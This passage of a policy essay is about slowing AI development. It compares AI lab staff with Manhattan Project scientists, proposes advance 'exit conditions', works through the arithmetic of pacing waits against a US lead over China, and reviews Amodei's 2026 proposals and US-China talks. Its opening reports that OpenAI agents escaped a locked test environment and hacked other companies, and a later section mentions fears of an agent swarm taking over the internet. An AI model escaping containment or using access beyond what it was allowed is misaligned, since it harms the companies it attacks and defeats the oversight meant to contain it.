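Sam Altman, who had warned American officials about a Chinese AGI project in 2017, began to talk about slowing down in the summer of 2026. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman called this the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". OpenAI paused some of its training, and Altman said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to adapt. Dario Amodei, who had also warned about China, began to talk about slowing down in September. His company, Anthropic, had already proposed a globally coordinated slowdown or pause in June, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development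 before humans lose control* (2026).

Both men were alarmed by what AI systems were doing and how fast they were improving, and neither gave new evidence about China as a reason. In the rule for when racing is worthwhile, their alarm raises *a*, the danger from haste, but does not change *p*, the chance that the rival is racing. Einstein's regret was about *p*. Altman could therefore stand by everything he has said about China and still want everyone to slow down.

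The same is true of the staff letter "Pacing the Frontier", which appeared on 28 July. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signers, all from companies building frontier models. Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) reported more than 1,200 a day later. The signers warned that automated AI research might advance faster than people could understand or control, and wrote that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

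In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger Zvi reproduces a count of the signers from the first evening, with staff numbers from LinkedIn.

| Company | Signers | Employees | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

These shares are small, but the signers included Amodei, several of Anthropic's other founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, and both companies endorsed the letter. Dean Ball, who helped write the White House's *Winning the Race* plan in 2025 and now works at OpenAI, also signed. He said he did not know whether slowing down would ever be necessary, but that having no plan for it would be negligent. Two other signers, Leo Gao and Micah Carroll of OpenAI, went further. Gao described a "deadly race" that nobody was willing to leave on their own, and Carroll feared that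 no nation would win it.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that superintelligence could wipe out humanity, thought the letter far too mild. He argued that officials would immediately close a bridge if engineers disagreed this much about whether it would collapse. Zvi replied that the careful wording made so many signatures possible. Skeptics suspected that the signers wanted to hype their products or have regulators shut out competitors. O'Callahan, who signed, answered in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026) that everyone he knew on the list was sincere. That may well be true, but the signers could be sincere and still be wrong, as could RAND's analysts.

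It is also unclear who should act first. The staff asked Washington for help because no company would slow down alone. But in a September letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws asked the companies to agree immediately on a pacing framework among themselves.

### Where AI staff differ from the atomic scientists

AI researchers can speak and leave far more freely than the Manhattan Project's scientists could. The people who signed "Pacing the Frontier" did so publicly, and some of their chief executives agreed with them. Szilard's petition was secret, and its versions were not all released until the early 1960s. Rotblat could not tell his colleagues why he was leaving. But AI staff still sign confidentiality agreements, and a national project could bring back much of the wartime secrecy. Objecting would be easier before such a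 project began.

AI researchers also work for companies that compete with one another. When Rotblat left, he could not have joined another atomic bomb project nearby. A researcher who leaves one AI company over safety can join another, or may be replaced by someone less worried, and in either case the race continues. This gives staff at several companies a reason to act together, as they did in July.

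Most AI researchers did not join their labs to beat China. DeepMind was founded in 2010 and OpenAI in 2015, before fear of losing to China took hold in Washington. Rotblat lost his reason for being at Los Alamos when he learned that Germany was not building a bomb. If AI researchers learned tomorrow that China had no crash program, most would still have their original reasons for working on AI, and their nearest competitor would still be another American company. The news would weaken the case for a government sprint, but it might not slow the companies much.

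The July signers acted earlier in the process than Szilard did. He finished his petition on 17 July 1945, the day after the first atomic test, when the army no longer needed his help to build a bomb. AI companies still depend on their researchers. That could change if the companies automate AI research, so their staff may have more influence now than in a few years.

### What an adviser should settle before urging a race

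An adviser should first distinguish what a rival could do from what it is doing. Szilard's first worry in 1939 was what would happen if Germany obtained the uranium that Belgians were mining in the Congo, according to the Nuclear Museum. Germany did capture a large stock of that ore but still had no crash program to build a bomb. An adviser who says that China is racing should give a rough probability for that claim and record the evidence behind it, so that others can tell later whether the evidence has changed.

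An adviser should also find out who would tell him if he was wrong about the rival. Einstein had no clearance. According to Norris, Groves tried to limit what the scientists heard about Germany to keep them working, and Rotblat found out the state of the German program because Chadwick chose to tell him. An adviser could support a project on the condition that he keeps getting intelligence about the rival and can discuss it with others on the project.

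Information alone would not have been enough for Feynman. *Remembering Joseph Rotblat*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests a remedy that takes almost no effort. Before starting a project that raises ethical doubts, the post's author writes down the reasons for joining and the situations in which it would be right to leave, and tries to show the notes to someone trustworthy. A friend with such notes could have asked Feynman in May 1945 why he was still working on the bomb.

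Agreeing on how a government may use the technology is harder, and the best time to try is while the government still needs the adviser. In 1940 the White House wanted Szilard's silence, and he traded it for research money. He might also have asked for a promise about how the bomb would be used, though he had little reason then to think he needed one. Someone advising on a national AI project could ask early who would control the finished system, whether anyone could use it against China if China had not attacked first, and who would have to approve its use.

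Even a written promise may not last. Roosevelt died three months before the first atomic test, and Truman had no obligation to the scientists. An adviser should therefore consider whether he would still want the project if a later president could use the result however he liked. If he would support the project only as a deterrent, he should probably not urge the government to pursue it.

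## Setting the conditions for slowing down in advance

An exit condition is a finding, named in advance, that would lead a program to slow down, change its aim or stop. The Manhattan Project had none, so when the British concluded in late 1943 that German work would not produce a bomb during the war, no rule required anyone in Washington to respond.

### What Roosevelt could have asked for in 1942

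When Groves took command in September 1942, Roosevelt could have put in writing that the country was hurrying because Germany might get the bomb first, and attached a condition to the project. Every three months, someone outside the project would report whether Germany had a uranium separation plant or a large reactor, and how likely it was that the Allies had missed one. If two reports in a row put the chance of a German bomb during the war below 10%, the president would decide again whether to go on, and how fast.

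Roosevelt would have received eight of these reports before the Alsos teams found the Strasbourg papers. The first few would have been nearly useless because the Allies knew so little. By early 1944 the British could probably have written two that met the condition.

He might well have continued, since the Americans had already built much of Oak Ridge and Hanford and were still fighting Japan. But he would have had to tell someone why, and the scientists who had joined because of Germany could have asked for his reasons. So an exit condition can be useful even if the program continues, because leaders must then admit that they have changed its aim.

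Someone other than Groves would also have needed to write the reports, because from September 1943 he ran both the American bomb project and the intelligence effort on the German one. A clear finding that Germany was not close to a bomb might have ended his own project. British intelligence did not answer to him, so it was better placed to judge German progress.

### Writing the condition for AI

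A rule for AI would need the same five parts. The last column below gives one possible version, with illustrative numbers.

| Part | Manhattan Project | A possible rule for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that justifies haste | Germany may get the bomb first | A Chinese developer would take the lead if American companies slowed down by three months |
| Evidence against it | Nobody named any | Chinese models trail by six months or more at two reviews in a row, and Beijing is not gathering scarce chips for one team |
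| Judge | Groves | A panel with its own access to intelligence and a budget that doesn't depend on the answer |
| Timing | No fixed reviews | Every three months |
| Consequence | None | Special money and powers lapse unless officials give a new reason for them |

"China is racing" is too vague for the top row, because it can refer to a state crash program or to companies that are close behind. If officials never say which one worries them, they can switch to the other whenever evidence contradicts the first.

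The rule must also require evidence that analysts can find. An exit condition of 5% would be useless to the official in the earlier example who allowed a 10% chance of perfect concealment, because no number of empty searches could lower that official's estimate to 5%.

If the condition for slowing down is secret, Beijing has no reason to meet it. But publishing it would tell Beijing what to fake, so the test should depend on something hard to disguise, such as where scarce chips go, and not on what Chinese labs publish.

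Reviews have to be frequent because the lead is short. If they were yearly, a rival eight months behind could catch up before the next one. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* suggests quarterly safety reports to a project's leaders, with extra ones whenever training grows by a set amount or a model shows a listed dangerous ability. It also recommends an emergency channel modeled on CRITIC, the American system for urgent intelligence. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time such news took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. An emergency channel works well for alarms, but news that China still had no program would never be urgent. Leaders would hear it reliably only if someone had to report on a fixed date.

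The rule in the last row of the table reverses the burden of proof. Under Groves, anyone who doubted the German threat had to prove that the doubt was justified. If a program's special powers lapsed by default, the people who wanted to keep hurrying would have to make their case again.

### Proposals that contain parts of such a rule

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* includes several of the features needed to set conditions for slowing down in advance. Congress would create a board of technical experts with the legal power to approve or refuse the training of new models. A team separate from the people managing the risks would estimate the chance of catastrophe at each checkpoint. A geopolitics division would track adversaries and prepare plans for events such as an adversary building AGI, threatening an attack or stealing a model. An exit condition would add a plan for what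 to do if the adversary turns out to have no AGI project.

The paper recommends that leaders be able to abandon the goal of building AGI quickly if there is evidence that they cannot do it safely. In the earlier rule for when racing is worthwhile, such evidence changes *a*, the danger from haste. A project could adopt all of these safety features and still spend years racing a rival that does not exist.

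*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, considers what a government would need to act on such a finding. It calls for countries to build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to halt dangerous AI work, before they agree on whether to use it. It argues that even people who doubt the danger should want that ability. Its open research questions include how to measure the American lead and how a national project could recognize that its strategy was too dangerous.

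### Dario Amodei's case, from 2024 to 2026

Dario Amodei has moved further toward setting advance conditions for slowing down than most people who once argued for staying ahead. In an October 2024 essay, he called for a coalition of democracies to "use AI to achieve robust military superiority" and hoped for an "eternal 1991", apparently a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed. Katzke and Futerman quote both phrases as language that would give China and Russia clear reason to fear for their security.

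*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) called for a slowdown for two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was the July incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked into other companies. Amodei feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet. He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment, but that even an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk.

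The essay proposed three steps:

- Each leading company would give outside evaluators roughly the access its own employees have.
- Companies and governments in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace.
- Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Its evaluators come from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. In November, they published a finding that AI help was making Anthropic's models improve nearly twice as fast.

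On 30 November, Amodei (2026) outlined legislation for the plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Companies would have to assess risks before training a new frontier model or using it internally, accept outside testing and admit embedded evaluators. The government could block the training or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. The most novel part would limit how quickly companies could use AI to improve AI. After training a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait "perhaps 60 to 90 days" before using it to help build the next one. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

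Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. It also delayed the first stage of training its next model from November to January, and will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by then, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026). The January review is a small exit condition with a date and a consequence, but Anthropic itself judges whether the progress is sufficient. Anthropic would also decide when to act on a broader promise in Amodei's essay. He believes AI can be built safely, but writes that the company would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

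### What the plan assumes about China

Amodei still calls a halt infeasible and undesirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". That reason assumes that China would go on to build very powerful AI if the United States stopped. Chinese companies might do so without a crash program, so proof that Beijing had none would weaken Amodei's case for speed only a little. A widening gap between American and Chinese models would weaken it more.

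The plan also assumes that the United States is far enough ahead to accept some delay and can hold China back meanwhile. Amodei wants tighter controls on chip exports, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists three bills he supports for this purpose. In early December Amodei also called for limits on distillation, according to EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* (2026).

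Days after the November essay, Anthropic's CEO went further and said he would back a pause if it were global and verifiable and included China, according to Betz's *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (2026). He put the chances of China joining at "very low" but added that "we should try", AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026) reports. Because this condition depends on China signing an agreement, it would remain unmet if China refused, even if China were not racing, and the United States would carry on.

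### How quickly waiting uses up a lead

Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that Amodei thinks American labs are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of China. His range is higher than the usual estimate of four to eight months. The table shows what share of a lead each wait would use if the rival did not slow down at all, assuming 30-day months.

| Lead | One 14-day wait | One 60-day wait | One 90-day wait | 90-day waits before the lead is gone |
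|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 12% | 50% | 75% | 1.3 |
| 6 months | 8% | 33% | 50% | 2 |
| 8 months | 6% | 25% | 38% | 2.7 |
| 9 months | 5% | 22% | 33% | 3 |
| 12 months | 4% | 17% | 25% | 4 |

A company that trained three much stronger models in a year and waited 90 days for each would wait about nine months in total, which is more than an eight-month lead would cover.

Each wait probably slows progress by less than its full length, because researchers can keep working with the previous model. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) estimates the effect with a forecasting model. In the model, the 60-to-90-day wait, starting in January 2027 and applied to every improvement, delayed the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's 14-day wait delayed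 the same milestones by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. The six-week training delay added only two or three days, though Lifland thinks the model slightly understates this. These figures are medians of very wide ranges.

By Lifland's figures, an eight-month lead would survive the whole policy, but a four-month lead might not. A government would therefore want to know which lead it had before deciding how long to wait.

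Slowing down gradually does not get around the limit. Suppose the United States has an eight-month lead and works at half speed while China continues as before. China gains half a month every month and catches up after 16 months. In that time, the Americans have done eight months' worth of work, so they have gained eight months for safety, exactly the size of their lead. In general, the extra time a country can gain before its rival catches up is

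lead × (1 − own speed) ÷ (rival's speed − own speed)

where 1 is the speed at which each side was going before. If the rival stays at 1, the answer is always the lead itself. If export controls or an agreement cut the rival's speed to 0.75, the Americans at half speed gain 16 months instead of eight.

Amodei hoped for an extra year or two without losing the American lead. Slowing down for a year would use up even a 12-month lead. The slowdown he wants is therefore possible only if China slows down too, either because it agrees to or because American restrictions work.

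An agency could tie the length of the wait to the measured lead, for example by letting waits use up half of the lead each year. With two major models a year, each wait could last 60 days if the lead were eight months and 30 days if it were four. But companies would then take fewer precautions as China got closer, which is when the danger is greatest in Armstrong and his colleagues' model of a race. A fixed minimum would prevent the wait from shrinking to nothing.

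### Objections from people who want more speed and from people who want less

According to Axios, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry is shaping the rules to suit itself. The rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so they would not directly burden a small newcomer. But if every leading company slows down equally, the leader keeps its lead. In September, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) observed that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, and asked whether the industry should police itself at all.

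This is a good reason to have someone else enforce the rules and judge the evidence about China, but a weaker reason to have no rules. The White House would not be an ideal judge either, since Trump has committed to staying ahead. A panel created by Congress, with members who could stay on after a president left, would be more independent than the White House or an AI company.

In November the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that warns of catastrophic risks, organized a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" because it warned against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, according to The Next Web. The organizers also pointed out that in February 2026 Anthropic had dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. The company had written conditions for stopping in advance, but nobody outside it could prevent it from removing them, whether it did so under competitive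 pressure or for other reasons.

Amodei argues that a leading company can pull others toward better safety practices, but admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz thinks this is a bad trade-off if Anthropic's own standards are inadequate, and he believes they are. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström compares the industry to a car in thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon. He writes that the 14-day wait amounts to slowing from 90 km/h to 85 when the driver needs to stop. If six more generations of models lie between the start of rapid self-improvement and a critical level of ability, as he supposes they might, the 14-day waits would total 84 days.

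The most common objection to a pause is that it would hand China the lead. Amodei shares this fear, so he rejects a pause by the United States alone. Lifland agrees that the American lead is too short, but he wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. He expects that making superintelligence safe will take many years of slowdown, and that only an international agreement could provide enough time. Under his plan, the United States would resume research only if the talks failed and the Chinese Communist Party seemed determined to race regardless.

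Lifland's proposal specifies what belief about China would justify haste, and makes restraint the default until someone shows that the belief is true. It would still need a test for when Beijing "seems determined". Beijing might refuse a deal because it distrusted American promises, and an official in Washington could easily mistake the refusal for a decision to race. Evidence that Beijing was concentrating its best chips would be a better test than the tone of the negotiations.

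### Official talks and what they could verify

*Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that the United States and China agreed at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 to start a new round of discussions on AI safety. They held the first in September, during trade consultations in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). During Xi Jinping's state visit later that month, they agreed to hold another round by November and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. On 11 November, Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had announced that the dialogue had begun.

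The White House calls its AI talks with China the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while China's State Council calls them the "AI Dialogue". ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) explains that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the name isn't evidence that either government is negotiating about superintelligence in the usual sense. The two governments have announced an exchange of views on risks and benefits and a way to report incidents, but no limit on what either country may build.

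About four months passed between the agreement to talk and the first session. If the United States had paused during that time, it would have used up half of an eight-month lead. Negotiators could save time by working out terms before a pause began.

Even without an agreement, the talks could provide evidence. Former American officials told Chow's newspaper, the South China Morning Post, that the talks give Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. An incident report would be particularly informative if it described something outsiders had not noticed, because Beijing would be revealing a secret by sending it.

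A pause would need much stronger evidence than that. Katzke and Futerman hoped that inspectors could easily tell a superintelligence project from civilian AI, but this looks less likely now that companies sell their most capable models to ordinary customers.

Amodei considers embedded evaluators the key to verifying promises about pace, and compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks. They could check how a company uses its newest model, which satellites cannot observe. But neither American nor Chinese labs would be likely to let the other country's inspectors see their best ideas. Each country could instead appoint its own evaluators and let the other check a narrow set of records, such as how much computing power a training run used and when it started. Inspectors would still need some way to find undeclared data centers.
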